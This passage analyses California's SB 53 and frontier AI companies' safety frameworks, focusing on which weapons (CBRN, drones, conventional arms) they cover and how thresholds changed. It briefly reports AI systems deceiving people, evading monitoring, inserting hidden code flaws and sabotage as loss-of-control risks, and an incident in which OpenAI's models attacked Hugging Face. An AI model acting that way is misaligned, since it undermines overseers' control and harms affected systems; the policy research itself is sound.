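The last category could have covered any weapon, including conventional ones. If a model had materially enabled a bombing that killed hundreds of people, a state lawyer could have argued that the harm was comparable to that of a chemical attack. The legislature had this broad definition available, but SB 53, the law it eventually enacted, uses a closed list without such a category.

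Newsom's veto doesn't explain the change. In his veto message, he criticised SB 1047 for covering only the largest and most expensive models and for ignoring whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, but he did not object to the list of harms. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) reprints the message.

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley. Their final report, published on 17 June 2025, advised policymakers to focus on "marginal risk", meaning risk beyond what society already accepts from earlier technologies such as search engines. The Frontier Model Forum's report, dated one day later, uses the same test and the same comparison with search engines, so by mid-2025 the idea was evidently common to industry and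 those seeking to regulate it.

The experts also described growing evidence for "AI-enabled hacking or biological attacks, and loss of control". That phrase doesn't mention chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons, so it can't be the source of their inclusion in SB 53.

### How SB 53's definition changed

The committee's analysis was for a hearing on 16 July 2025, and its staff wrote a second *SB 53* analysis (2025) for a hearing on 11 September. The two analyses show how the definition narrowed over the summer.

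| | Draft of 8 July 2025 | Version of 5 September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths or serious injuries | More than 100 | More than 50 |
| Event | A single incident, scheme or course of conduct | A single incident |
| Weapons | Expert-level help in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon | The same |
| Cyberattacks | Conducting one or assisting in one | Conducting one with no meaningful human oversight |
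| Other crimes by a model | Extortion, theft, or a serious or violent felony, with limited human intervention | Murder, assault, extortion or theft, with no meaningful human oversight |
| Place in the bill | A separate definition of "dangerous capability" | Inside the definition of "catastrophic risk" |

The July committee amendments lowered the threshold from 100 people to 50, and the analysis gives no reason for the change. The lower threshold brought smaller attacks within the definition, but only attacks of the listed kinds. A conventional bombing directed by people was outside the definition at either threshold.

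The reason for merging "dangerous capabilities" into "catastrophic risk" is clearer. The July amendments would have required developers to set thresholds for both, and to report to the attorney general the first time a model reached one. A coalition of trade groups led by the California Chamber of Commerce complained that the bill's overlapping terms were confusing, and asked for a narrower set of risks that left out blackmail, theft by deception and cyber threats, among other things. In September the Assembly committee's staff listed the merger among several changes made "to address opposition concerns".

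The weapon clause stayed the same through these changes, while the clauses around it became narrower. The July draft covered a model that helped a human carry out a cyberattack. By September, the draft covered only a model that carried out the attack itself, without meaningful oversight. That left CBRN weapons as the only case in which helping a person was enough for a model to be covered.

The final version also omits the July draft's phrase "serious or violent felony". California's statutory list of serious felonies includes arson and exploding a destructive device with intent to injure someone, so the draft covered a model that set off a bomb largely by itself. The final version still covers such a model if its conduct would be murder or assault. The omission matters mainly for attacks on property, such as a model burning down an empty industrial site worth more than $1 billion.

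In both analyses, the committee's staff justified the list with the experts' idea of marginal risk. They wrote that each listed capability, "prior to the advent of frontier models, would have required expert-level knowledge". This is a good reason to include nerve agents and new pathogens. But it also applies to guided missiles, which take great expertise to build, and doesn't apply to assault, which takes none.

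The evidence staff cited was also narrower than the list. For biological weapons, they described a classroom exercise at MIT in which students used chatbots to identify four potential pandemic pathogens within an hour. For chemical weapons, they cited a 2022 experiment in which researchers altered a drug-design system and it generated 40,000 potential chemical warfare agents in six hours. That system was a specialised tool, not a general-purpose model. Staff cited nothing on radiological or nuclear weapons. Most likely, CBRN entered the bill as a ready-made category, and nobody assessed the four types individually or compared them with other weapons.

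### What the legislature took from companies

The July draft of SB 53 included a finding that developers had "already voluntarily committed" to creating safety protocols and releasing the results of risk assessments. The final act's finding is stronger because it describes major developers as having "established" frameworks, not just promised them.

There is also direct evidence that drafters borrowed particular points from developers. When the Assembly committee added the duty to disclose capability thresholds, its staff called such thresholds "ubiquitous" and quoted Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, on cyberattacks, and OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini, on biological threats. The committee also added a revenue test of $100 million, and staff noted that Anthropic had recently referred to the same figure. The test was later raised to $500 million.

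This evidence supports mirroring for the framework itself, its thresholds and the original test of company size, but it doesn't concern the choice of weapons. The wording of SB 1047 is a more obvious source for that choice, since the bill named the same four types in 2024, when few companies had published a framework.

Neither analysis discusses conventional weapons, and neither do the letters from Anthropic, advocacy groups and trade associations that the committee reprinted in them. Someone could still have raised the subject at a hearing or in a letter that the committee did not reprint.

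The nearest thing to a discussion is a footnote in both analyses about the *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, which staff used for their summary of AI risks. Staff explained there that the review does not address lethal autonomous weapons, because these are "typically narrow AI systems specifically developed for that purpose". SB 53 applies only to general-purpose models, so the same reasoning might explain why nobody brought up autonomous targeting. But it's a weak reason to ignore the subject, because staff reported in the same analyses that developers had tested general-purpose AI agents at controlling robots, with some success. The reasoning also doesn't apply to explosives, where the worry is a chatbot's advice.

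### What developers asked lawmakers for

Anthropic published a proposal for a transparency law on 7 July 2025, one day before Wiener's amended draft. The company asked lawmakers to require frameworks covering CBRN harms and harms from misaligned autonomous models. Both documents name the same four types of weapon, but the draft is unlikely to have taken them from a proposal published only a day earlier. In its September letter supporting SB 53, reprinted by the Assembly committee, Anthropic did not ask for changes to the list. It argued that without the law, companies could face growing incentives to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete.

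By June 2026, Anthropic's list of weapons was shorter. In its *Advanced AI Framework*, a set of proposals mainly for the US federal government, Anthropic (2026) asked for compulsory testing in four areas: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, and automated research and development that could worsen the other three. It chose these because it thought frontier AI could plausibly enable them soon, and because the damage would be serious and hard to undo. It gave no separate reason for leaving out chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, and it did not mention conventional ones.

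Anthropic also recommended defining catastrophic risk in line with SB 53. Under its plan, a chemical attack would presumably still count as a catastrophic risk, and developers would have to report one that occurred, but they would not have to test every advanced model for its ability to help with one. The plan leaves room for additions because the company expected the covered risks to need adjustment over time.

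The proposal is some evidence against a strong form of anchoring. Six months after SB 53 took effect, a company subject to it asked lawmakers for a different list of priorities. The company's list left out three of the law's four weapon types and added automated research, which SB 53 doesn't name. This doesn't show that the company changed its own tests, but the law had evidently not fixed the company's view of which risks matter most.

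OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, then asked California to strengthen it in August 2026. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company wanted the law to require developers to monitor new models during training and evaluation for serious incidents, such as breaking into computer systems, and to set stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development. Darren Kimura, chief executive of a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such rules might be needed but could also protect OpenAI from smaller competitors, who would find them harder to afford.

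The request came a month after OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, and it dealt with the kind of failure that had allowed the attack. It concerned what developers must do about risks SB 53 already covers. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported no proposal to change the definition of catastrophic risk or add to its list of weapons.

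## Which weapons the current frameworks name

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI almost certainly exceed SB 53's revenue and computing thresholds, and each has a public framework. As far as those documents show, none of the five has a threshold for explosives, firearms, missiles or any other conventional weapon. Meta comes closest. It describes a model using a swarm of drones to kill people, but counts this among the risks it isn't ready to measure. Some of the companies also do less about radiological and nuclear weapons than the law's list of four weapon types would suggest.

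### The documents and their legal status

OpenAI and Anthropic each identify their compliance framework as the one SB 53 requires. Anthropic released its framework on 19 December 2025. It was the first major AI company to set out how it would comply, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025).

Anthropic has summarised its compliance framework twice, in that announcement and on its Transparency Hub, which it last updated in July 2026. Both list the risk domains and mention a system of tiers, but neither gives the thresholds. The evidence on Anthropic comes from these summaries, which could easily omit a passing mention of explosives in the full text.

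The other three companies' frameworks don't name SB 53. Google does not designate its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026, version 3.1) as a compliance document for any law. The framework refers to SB 53 only indirectly, in a footnote that links to Anthropic's announcement. The second version of Meta's Advanced AI Scaling Framework, published in April 2026, doesn't name the act either. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), which took effect on 30 June, cites the EU Code of Practice but no American state law.

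It still makes sense to treat these three as compliance frameworks. The act doesn't include naming the law among the ten topics a framework must cover, and the contents of these three are consistent with its requirements. Meta, for instance, promises to give "relevant authorities" a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, as SB 53 requires. But because the frameworks don't name the law, a company might argue in court that a particular promise was voluntary.

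Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) commits the company to a first round of tests on any model that counts as a frontier model under the EU AI Act, SB 53 or the RAISE Act.

Amazon and NVIDIA both list CBRN weapons in their voluntary safety policies. Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* predates SB 53, and Amazon doesn't appear to have published a separate framework for the law. METR does not include NVIDIA among the nine companies whose policies set capability thresholds. It is unclear whether either company has trained a model large enough for SB 53 to apply.

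### What a search of the texts turns up

A word search is a crude method, but anyone can repeat it. None of the frameworks from OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI contains the terms "conventional", "explosive", "munition", "missile", "firearm", "military" or "autonomous weapon". Two use "targeting" in senses unrelated to weapons. Google writes about safeguards targeting a capability, and Meta about scammers targeting victims. Of the search terms, only "drone" turns up a reference to a weapon, in Meta's framework.

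A search like this misses synonyms, so the passages where companies identify risks are a better guide. They add two items. xAI wants to prevent the use of its models for "large-scale violence", and OpenAI lists murder and assault by a model acting on its own as a form of loss of control.

| Company | Weapons named | Weapons with thresholds | Anything beyond CBRN | Process for adding domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
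| OpenAI | CBRN | Biological and chemical | Murder or assault by a model acting alone; no weapon named | Assessment at least yearly, with the legal team overseeing updates |
| Anthropic | CBRN | Tiers for CBRN, contents not in its summaries | None in its summaries | Described only as "dynamic and evolving" |
| Google | CBRN | CBRN as a single domain | None | Continuing search for other domains; yearly review |
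| Meta | Chemical and biological; radiological and nuclear as "emerging" | Chemical and biological | Swarms of commercial drones, with no threshold | Expert workshops and four criteria; update at least yearly |
| xAI | CBRN, "weapons of mass destruction" | None set out | "Large-scale violence" | Four-step identification of risks |
| Microsoft | CBRN | CBRN, rated from low to critical | None among its five tracked capabilities | Red teaming, horizon scanning and monitoring of incidents |

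Outside surveys show the same focus. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that nearly all published frameworks set triggers for CBRN and offensive cyber capabilities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists no weapons among the additional domains that a minority of frameworks cover.

### Radiological and nuclear weapons

A company can name all four types of weapon without having a threshold for each of them. OpenAI's framework is the clearest example.

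OpenAI's CBRN category covers help with the "design, development, acquisition, release, distribution, and use" of the weapons or their materials, and it includes accidents as well as attacks. SB 53's weapon clause mentions only creation and release. OpenAI's category therefore covers more kinds of help than the law does, but the same four kinds of weapon.

The three tiers that OpenAI uses to rate a model are much narrower than the category:

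- At Tier 1, the model adds little to what a search engine or public source already offers, or gives minor help to experts.
- At Tier 2, it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021.
- At Tier 3, it lets an expert develop a dangerous new threat, for which the example is a biological agent, or it can carry out the whole production of a biological threat through connected equipment without human intervention.

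OpenAI's CBRN category covers radiological weapons, but its description of Tier 2 names only biological and chemical threats. A model that gave a novice detailed, accurate help with a radiological weapon would therefore not meet that description. OpenAI acknowledges that it builds its safeguards "principally" against biological and chemical threats.

Much as in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI justifies this by pointing to the classified knowledge and physical barriers involved in building a nuclear weapon. It lists "ballistics" among the barriers, along with fissile material and specialised equipment. It promises to keep working on threat models for nuclear and radiological risks and to consult national security officials about how to assess them.

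Meta goes further and leaves both types out of its three main areas of catastrophic risk. It lists them in a later section on "emerging" outcomes, which it thinks could be catastrophic but can't yet evaluate well enough to include in the main areas. Meta reasons that the main obstacle to a nuclear weapon is getting the material, which a model can't supply. It will continue to ask experts "whether and how" to test for these risks, so it hasn't yet committed to testing for them.

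These are good reasons for giving nuclear weapons a low priority, but they are much weaker for radiological ones. A simple radiological weapon, or dirty bomb, needs no fissile material or classified design. It can be made from ordinary explosives and a radioactive source of the kind that hospitals and industry use. Strong sources are hard to steal and dangerous to handle, and a dirty bomb would probably kill few people through radiation. But evacuating and cleaning up a city centre could plausibly cost more than $1 billion, SB 53's threshold for property damage. Neither OpenAI nor Meta gives a separate reason for setting radiological weapons aside.

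The dirty bomb also shows how odd the boundary is. Most of these frameworks would cover advice on its explosive charge, because that would be help with a radiological weapon, but none would cover the same advice if the charge had no radioactive source.

OpenAI's mention of ballistics raises a similar problem. If "ballistics" means the engineering needed to fire or deliver a nuclear weapon, then a model good at missile design would weaken one of the barriers OpenAI relies on. The framework has no tier that would measure that skill.

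Google treats CBRN as a single domain with two thresholds. A model reaches the higher one, a "Critical Capability Level", if it helps people with low to medium resources enough to cause additional harm "at severe scale" in Google's reference scenarios. It reaches the lower one, a "Tracked Capability Level", if its help creates a material risk of CBRN attacks with "significant but not severe harm". Google does not define "severe" or "significant" by a number of deaths. It also does not publish the reference scenarios, so there may be one for each type of weapon, or several for pathogens and none for radiation.

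Google's lower threshold weakens the argument that most bombings are too small to include in a framework. Google now tracks CBRN attacks that fall short of severe harm, and a conventional bombing could do as much damage as some of those. Google could still argue that frontier AI adds less to a bomber's abilities than to a poisoner's, but it could no longer justify leaving bombs out on size alone.

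xAI also handles the four types together, and describes filters for questions about CBRN risks in general. Its actual safeguards have been less even. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) found that Grok 4, an xAI model released in 2025, had dedicated filters for biological and chemical weapons but relied on system prompts, the standing instructions a company gives its model, for radiological and nuclear ones. xAI may have extended the filters since then, or its 2026 framework may just describe them loosely.

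Anthropic's compliance framework covers all four CBRN types, according to the company's Transparency Hub, while the thresholds in its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy currently cover only chemical and biological weapons. The document Anthropic wrote for the law therefore names more weapons than the one describing what the company considers best practice, as anchoring would predict. But California's law can't fully explain the difference, because the EU Code also names CBRN and the compliance framework serves "other regulatory requirements" besides SB 53.

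The law names radiological and nuclear weapons, but OpenAI and Meta still have no working threshold for either. If explosives were added to the statutory list, a company might therefore name them in its framework without setting a threshold or running a test. SB 53 requires companies to describe the thresholds they use, but probably doesn't require one for each weapon.

### Meta's drone swarms

One of Meta's "emerging" outcomes, under the heading "Physical autonomy", involves a conventional weapon. Meta considers models that plan and coordinate large operations with many machines, such as drone swarms, faster or more cheaply than human operators could. It also considers models that run water treatment plants, power grids or robots and could cause harm by acting maliciously themselves or by being manipulated by an attacker.

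Meta gives the sample outcome of large-scale death, injury or property damage from the operation of physical systems. In the accompanying scenario, a model uses machinery such as "swarms of commercial drones" to injure or kill people, or to destroy infrastructure, much more easily than human operators could. The enabling ability is controlling physical devices for a malicious purpose without meaningful human oversight after a human gives the initial direction. The oversight condition repeats the wording of SB 53's autonomous-conduct clause.

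Meta also suggests that it might begin testing by putting the model in a simple simulated environment and giving it a task, such as flying a drone from down the street to land on a particular piece of furniture inside a house. If the model could neither do this nor write software to do it, Meta might conclude that it could not do such tasks in the real world. If the model passed, Meta could test it again in a controlled physical setting. Meta mentions monitoring for queries that look like attempts to coordinate or control physical systems as a possible safeguard.

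Meta's discussion of drone swarms is the most concrete treatment of a conventional weapon in any of the frameworks. It is more detailed than Meta's discussion of nuclear weapons, which is a short paragraph with no sample scenario or proposed test. The drone swarm example shows that a company can write a conventional-weapons scenario in the same format it uses for nerve agents, and that a first test need not involve classified information.

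But very little of this is binding. Meta "may first define" the simulated test and "could consider" the physical one. The results don't affect a model's rating, which depends only on the three main areas (cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control). Meta makes a slightly firmer commitment to publish a new report on a released model if a significant change materially increases its capabilities in those areas, and it gives adding robotics control as an example. But that commitment would clearly apply only if controlling a robot mattered for one of the three areas.

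The scenario is also narrow. It covers a model that operates the drones, but not a person who asks a model how to arm a drone and then flies it by hand. It doesn't mention the explosives a drone might carry. Meta would use publicly available software to connect the model to the drones in its test, because anyone with better private software, it assumes, could probably build a specialised model or run the operation manually. That is reasonable for judging what a general-purpose model adds, but the test would show little about what an army or an arms manufacturer could do with the same model.

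Meta says it is waiting because methods for evaluating these risks are still too undeveloped. That's fair for a swarm attacking a crowd, which is hard to simulate realistically, but less convincing for the furniture test, which Meta describes in enough detail that a small team could presumably build it.

### Violence, mass destruction and murder

xAI's phrase "large-scale violence" is the only wording in these frameworks that plainly extends to a massacre with guns or bombs. xAI uses it once, in a passage about preventing the use of its models for "weapons of mass destruction and large-scale violence". The heading above the passage is about CBRN risks, and violence then drops out. The heightened safeguards apply to weapons of mass destruction, and so do the benchmarks that xAI "may utilize".

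"Weapons of mass destruction" could include ordinary bombs under some definitions. US federal criminal law defines the term that way, so prosecutors could charge the surviving Boston Marathon bomber with using a weapon of mass destruction. xAI writes that the term includes CBRN agents, so it could cover other weapons too, but xAI doesn't define it, and its one detailed example is the synthesis of chemical warfare agents. Most readers would take the term to mean CBRN.

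xAI does have a more general rule. It trains its public models to decline requests that show clear intent to commit a crime, and a request for help with a bombing would usually be one. This governs how the model responds, though, and xAI doesn't promise to measure how much the model could help a bomber who got past the refusal.

OpenAI says its definition of systemic risk includes the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. Unlike SB 53, that statement doesn't limit the incident to particular weapons or behaviours, so it would cover a bombing that killed 80 people with a model's help.

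Two facts limit how much this matters. OpenAI also says that "systemic" refers to the catastrophic risks defined in California's act and the systemic risks defined in the EU's, so California's limits still apply to at least half of the definition. And a bombing that people plan and carry out does not fit any of the four risk categories that the framework "currently" addresses. Still, OpenAI could add conventional weapons as a fifth category without rewriting its basic definition.

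A drone attack by an unsupervised model is easier to classify, because OpenAI's loss-of-control category includes conduct that would be murder or assault if a human did it. But the tiers in that category measure how well a model completes complex projects, deceives people and evades monitoring, and the examples mostly involve software, such as inserting hidden flaws into code. A model could reach the highest tier without ever controlling a physical device, and unusual skill at flying drones would not move a model up a tier.

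Google's misalignment threshold works similarly. A model reaches it when it understands its situation and can get round basic oversight well enough that Google can't rule out the model significantly undermining human control. Such a model might go on to misuse a weapon, but the threshold doesn't depend on which weapons it could operate. This makes some sense, because a developer that can stop a model from escaping control doesn't need a separate test for everything the model might do afterwards. The approach is weaker for an attack that a person starts deliberately and then leaves to the model, because the model doesn't need to escape anyone's control to carry it out.

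### How a company could add a weapon

Every company whose framework is available in full leaves room to add risks. Google's passage on this is probably the most open-ended. Google commits to keep checking for other domains that could produce serious harm and to revise its approach "as appropriate".

This commits Google to keep looking for risks. If it stopped entirely, it would violate its own framework, and the state could seek a penalty if Google relies on that framework for SB 53. But Google doesn't promise to consider any particular weapon, to publish a list of the risks it has considered, or to explain why it rejected one. The words "as appropriate" leave the decision to Google. Google will also review the framework at least once a year and "may" then update its risk domains.

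To compare the companies' procedures, suppose that in 2027 a safety researcher finds that a new model enables people with no engineering training to build guided missiles.

At Meta, the researcher could take the finding to one of the workshops the company holds with experts to identify new catastrophic outcomes. If the experts identify one, the next step is to design a test for it. Meta writes that it "will also include" risks that its threat modelling identifies and that meet its four criteria, which is firmer than Google's wording. But Meta decides whether a risk meets the criteria, and it could put missiles on the emerging list with drone swarms. Meta must justify its yearly update, so an addition would at least leave a public record.

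At Microsoft, the finding could come from open-ended red teaming, research reviews, incident reports or what it calls horizon scanning. Microsoft would then assess the severity and likelihood of the harm. It uses the framework for large-scale risks to national security or public safety, and handles the rest through its general AI governance programme. Guided missiles in the hands of amateurs would seem to qualify on both grounds. A conventional weapon perhaps fits most naturally into Microsoft's framework, of all these companies' frameworks, because Microsoft defines the scope by the kind of threat rather than by a list.

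xAI describes four steps. It compiles a taxonomy of risks, analyses their characteristics, identifies the systemic ones, and develops scenarios and mitigations for each of those. It also writes that it continuously checks whether emerging domains meet its "significance and severity thresholds". The framework doesn't contain those thresholds, so an outsider could not tell whether guided missiles had met them.

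OpenAI has the most bureaucratic procedure for changing its framework. Its Safety Advisory Group, the heads of several departments, the general counsel or senior executives may propose a change. The legal department then oversees the process and determines which updates the framework needs. Material changes go to a board committee, and OpenAI publishes them with a justification within 30 days. OpenAI assesses the framework at least once every 12 months, taking account of changes in law, model capabilities, incidents and industry practice.

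The legal department's role makes some sense, because OpenAI wrote this framework to meet legal requirements. But it also makes OpenAI unlikely to add a weapon that no law mentions to this framework, because a lawyer deciding which updates are necessary will usually start with what the law requires. The safety team could more easily propose adding missiles to the Preparedness Framework, a voluntary document that sets out OpenAI's own approach to the most serious risks.

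Anthropic's Transparency Hub calls the company's system for identifying risks "dynamic and evolving" and says the company adjusts it based on how people use its models. The Hub also lists domains that Anthropic studies outside its two frameworks, including discrimination, child safety and election integrity, but that list doesn't include conventional weapons either.

Each company judges its own discoveries, and no framework gives an outside body the power to add a domain, though several companies consult outside experts. The Future of Life Institute made a broader criticism in July 2026, concluding that the leading companies' frameworks had "weak teeth" because they sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and clear authority to make decisions. The institute's own index also separates weapons of war from the frameworks. When it began grading military use of AI in 2026,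 it put the subject under "Current Harms" rather than "Safety Frameworks" or "Risk Assessment".

### What silence can show

SB 53 lets companies redact their published frameworks, but it seems unlikely that any company has used this power to hide an entire risk domain, such as explosives. The word "explosives" alone would hardly fit any of the permitted reasons for redaction, and companies already name nerve agents and dangerous pathogens in public. Companies must also describe what they redact where they can do so safely, and the frameworks of OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI contain no notice of a missing domain.

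Companies are much more likely to withhold details than whole domains. Meta does not publish the full steps in its threat scenarios, or every ability a model would need to carry them out, because it is still working out how to balance openness with security. Anthropic redacts parts of its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, a public list of safety goals, to protect intellectual property and keep attackers from learning too much about current safeguards. A hidden scenario inside a published domain is therefore quite possible. For example, Google's unpublished reference scenarios could include a dirty bomb and the explosives in it.

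A framework's failure to mention a weapon is weaker evidence about whether the company tests for it, because companies also test for harms that their frameworks leave out. Anthropic tries to get its models to violate its Usage Policy, which governs what customers may do, and gives fraud and inciting violence as examples. It also works with outside experts to test a range of topics under that policy. Meta notes that its final decision to release a model may depend on factors beyond its framework. Either company could be testing whether its models help with bombs without mentioning this in its framework.

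If a framework omits a weapon, readers can't tell whether the company decided to leave it out. When Meta considered a risk and set it aside, it named the risk, gave a reason and described what it would need to know. No company has done that for explosives, firearms or missiles. Each may have discussed them and judged them unimportant, left them to its rules for users, or never raised the subject.

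## What changed in the frameworks after the laws passed

In the ten months after Newsom signed SB 53, none of the five companies published a threshold for a conventional weapon, though three changed what they wrote about such weapons. Meta added its drone-swarm scenario, Anthropic mentioned "weapons development" in its voluntary policy, and xAI removed a promise of extra safeguards against mass violence. Most of the other relevant changes concerned legal wording, radiological and nuclear weapons, or harmful manipulation, which the EU Code of Practice names as a risk but SB 53 does not.

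All five companies already had a framework when Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) gives their dates, from April for OpenAI to 22 September for Google. Google's version is the weakest baseline because it appeared a week before the signing, when the final text of the bill was already public.

OpenAI and Anthropic each have a voluntary framework and a separate compliance framework. A domain that appears only in the compliance framework may cover work the company was already doing.

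| Company | Documents compared | Domains added | Domains dropped or merged | Weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | August 2025, December 2025, June 2026 | Harmful manipulation (June) | None | Safeguards against "mass violence" kept in December, gone in June |
| Meta | Versions 1.1 and 2 | Loss of control | None | Radiological weapons, nuclear weapons and drone swarms added as "emerging" |
| Google | Versions 3.0 and 3.1 | None | Misalignment merged with AI research | Same four types; lower CBRN threshold added |
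| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework and compliance framework | Harmful manipulation, loss of control | AI self-improvement now part of loss of control | Radiological and nuclear weapons move from a research list to a named category |
| Anthropic, voluntary | Responsible Scaling Policy 2.2 and 3.0 | Sabotage by AI systems | None | Radiological and nuclear weapons lose their thresholds; "weapons development" appears |
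| Anthropic, compliance | Responsible Scaling Policy 2.2 and compliance framework | Cyber offence, sabotage and loss of control, later harmful manipulation | AI research is not in the published summaries | All four CBRN types |

### Conventional weapons

xAI (2025) published a Risk Management Framework on 20 August 2025 that promised "heightened safeguards" for several kinds of prompt. They included prompts that risked leading to "large-scale violence, terrorism", or the use of weapons of mass destruction. One example was a request for step-by-step instructions for committing mass violence, which would have covered a request for help with bombing a crowd.

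xAI (2025) rewrote the document for SB 53 on 30 December and kept both the promise and the example. It added that the risks it covers include, but are "not limited to", catastrophic risk as California defines it. The change came in the version that took effect on 30 June 2026. There xAI (2026) promises heightened safeguards only for weapons of mass destruction, and the example is a request for help with making common chemical warfare agents.

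This is the only case in which one of the five companies removed wording that covered conventional weapons. It looks like anchoring, and the timing suggests that the EU Code had more influence than SB 53. The wording survived the rewrite for SB 53 and disappeared when xAI reorganised its framework around the Code's four risks. In 2025 the passage came under a general heading on malicious use. In 2026 xAI put what was left of it under a heading on CBRN risks, which doesn't cover bombings. Quite possibly xAI dropped the bombing example because it no longer fitted under any of the headings, and not because anyone had decided to stop worrying about bombs.

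The removal may not have changed much in practice either. In 2025 xAI wrote that it used benchmarks to measure how well its models resisted facilitating large-scale violence. But the four it named cover virology, laboratory protocols, hacking, and hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, not bombs or guns. In June xAI also slightly broadened its basic refusal policy, which had applied to crimes that risk severe harm to others and now applies to any request that shows clear intent to commit a crime.

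In version 1.1 of its framework, Meta (2025) covered only cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons. It called these the most urgent outcomes and contrasted them with "a wide range of theoretical risks" that its technology might never pose. By April 2026, Meta had added a section on emerging risks that included drone swarms.

The drone scenario's condition about human oversight comes from SB 53's autonomous-conduct clause, which doesn't mention any weapon. But someone imagining a model committing murder unsupervised will probably soon think of an armed drone. The clause is therefore the most plausible way California's law could have brought a conventional weapon into a framework. Meta's researchers may instead have thought of drones first, and a lawyer may have added the phrase later. Meta's change log lists the new risk areas without reasons, so it doesn't settle which happened.

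Anthropic made its addition in its voluntary framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Version 3.0, in force from 24 February 2026, includes a threshold for AI that could fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams. The threshold applies in fields where fast progress could threaten international security or upset the balance of power. Anthropic gives energy, robotics, weapons development and AI as examples. The policy does not limit "weapons development" to CBRN, so the term would naturally include missiles and military drones.

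For now, Anthropic evaluates models only for their ability to automate AI research, which it considers a current strength of AI systems and easier to assess than other fields. Its working test is whether a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. A model could be very good at designing missiles and still not meet that test. The threshold also mainly concerns a state or large organisation overtaking its rivals, so it would do little to identify a model that helps an amateur build a bomb. Anthropic hopes to develop measures for other fields over time.

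Anthropic added a threshold for automated research, although SB 53 doesn't name any kind of automated research and the risk falls outside the law's definition. The company put the threshold in its voluntary policy, which was the legally cautious choice.

### Radiological and nuclear weapons

SB 53 names two weapon types that developers mostly neglect. They are a better test of anchoring than explosives, because the law gives companies a reason to cover those two types.

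Anthropic did opposite things in its two documents. In March 2025, it added a second CBRN threshold to its voluntary policy, for models that could substantially help the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. That August, it described its voluntary thresholds as covering CBRN weapons as a group. Version 3.0 of the policy has thresholds only for chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic issued version 3.1 in April 2026, and in July its summary of the thresholds still listed only those two types.

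Anthropic had named all four types in its compliance framework only two months before version 3.0. In a footnote to version 3.0, Anthropic explains that it uses "catastrophic risk" there in its plain meaning, for harms such as existential threats, and leaves SB 53's definition to separate compliance documents.

This fits anchoring, but only for the compliance framework. The law may have made it easier for Anthropic to narrow its voluntary policy, because it could do so without seeming to abandon the two weapon types altogether. Anthropic hasn't said this, and the policy's change log describes version 3.0 only as a comprehensive rewrite and links to a separate explanation.

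The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) lists nuclear and radiological weapons under the Research Categories of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI has since moved them to the CBRN category of its compliance framework. The change was smaller than it looks, because that category still has no tier for them.

xAI's December 2025 text shows even more plainly that a company can quote the law without adopting a test. xAI reproduced SB 53's whole definition in a footnote, including the words "radiological" and "nuclear". Several pages later, it repeated a paragraph from August in which it concluded that its models did not substantially increase the likelihood of anyone misusing nuclear or radiological materials. It was reasonably confident that the models had not learned sensitive nuclear information that wasn't already public. It also thought that strict controls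 on nuclear material would stop anyone from acting on what the models did know.

In June 2026 xAI removed that paragraph and began to treat the four weapon types together, but the new text is less specific about all of them. xAI also removed its only published numerical limit for weapons, which was that a model should answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on an internal biology and chemistry benchmark.

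Meta comes closest to a direct test of anchoring. Before the law, its framework covered biological and chemical weapons but not radiological or nuclear weapons. If the law's list determined what Meta tests, Meta should have added both. In April 2026 it named both, but only as emerging risks without thresholds, which is partial support for anchoring.

Google treated CBRN as a single domain before the law and still does.

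### Wording taken from the law

OpenAI borrowed the most from SB 53 for its compliance framework. It took the figures of 50 deaths and $1 billion, the list of four crimes, the words "foreseeable and material", and the list of activities ("development, storage, use, or deployment").

OpenAI did not copy SB 53 exactly. The law counts serious injuries together with deaths, but OpenAI mentions only "fatalities". A chemical attack that seriously injured 80 people and killed nobody would meet the law's figure but not OpenAI's, although OpenAI's definition is open-ended enough to include it.

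Fifty deaths is far below the Preparedness Framework's threshold for severe harm, but the tiers suggest that OpenAI didn't start testing for smaller attacks. Tier 2 for CBRN repeats the Preparedness Framework's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry almost word for word, and neither gives a number of deaths. The loss-of-control tiers don't mention extortion or theft, so OpenAI included the law's list of crimes in a definition without building a test around it.

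OpenAI also does not tie its voluntary Preparedness Framework to the figures in the laws. The company says the framework "may use different definitions of catastrophic risk" and does not depend on the computing thresholds in any law.

xAI also changed its threshold for harm. In August 2025, its framework focused on events that could cause more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. In December, xAI replaced those figures with SB 53's definition, which lowered the threshold from 100 people to 50. The August figures may have come from legislation too, since New York's first RAISE bill used 100 people and $1 billion, and SB 53's July draft also used 100 people. If so, the August text was already partly a response to expected laws, but xAI may also have chosen the figures independently.

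Version 2 of Meta's framework borrows from the laws in several places. Meta now counts any model trained with at least 10^26 operations as frontier AI. It is also developing a way for staff to report a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety", the phrase SB 53 uses for dangers covered by its whistleblower rules.

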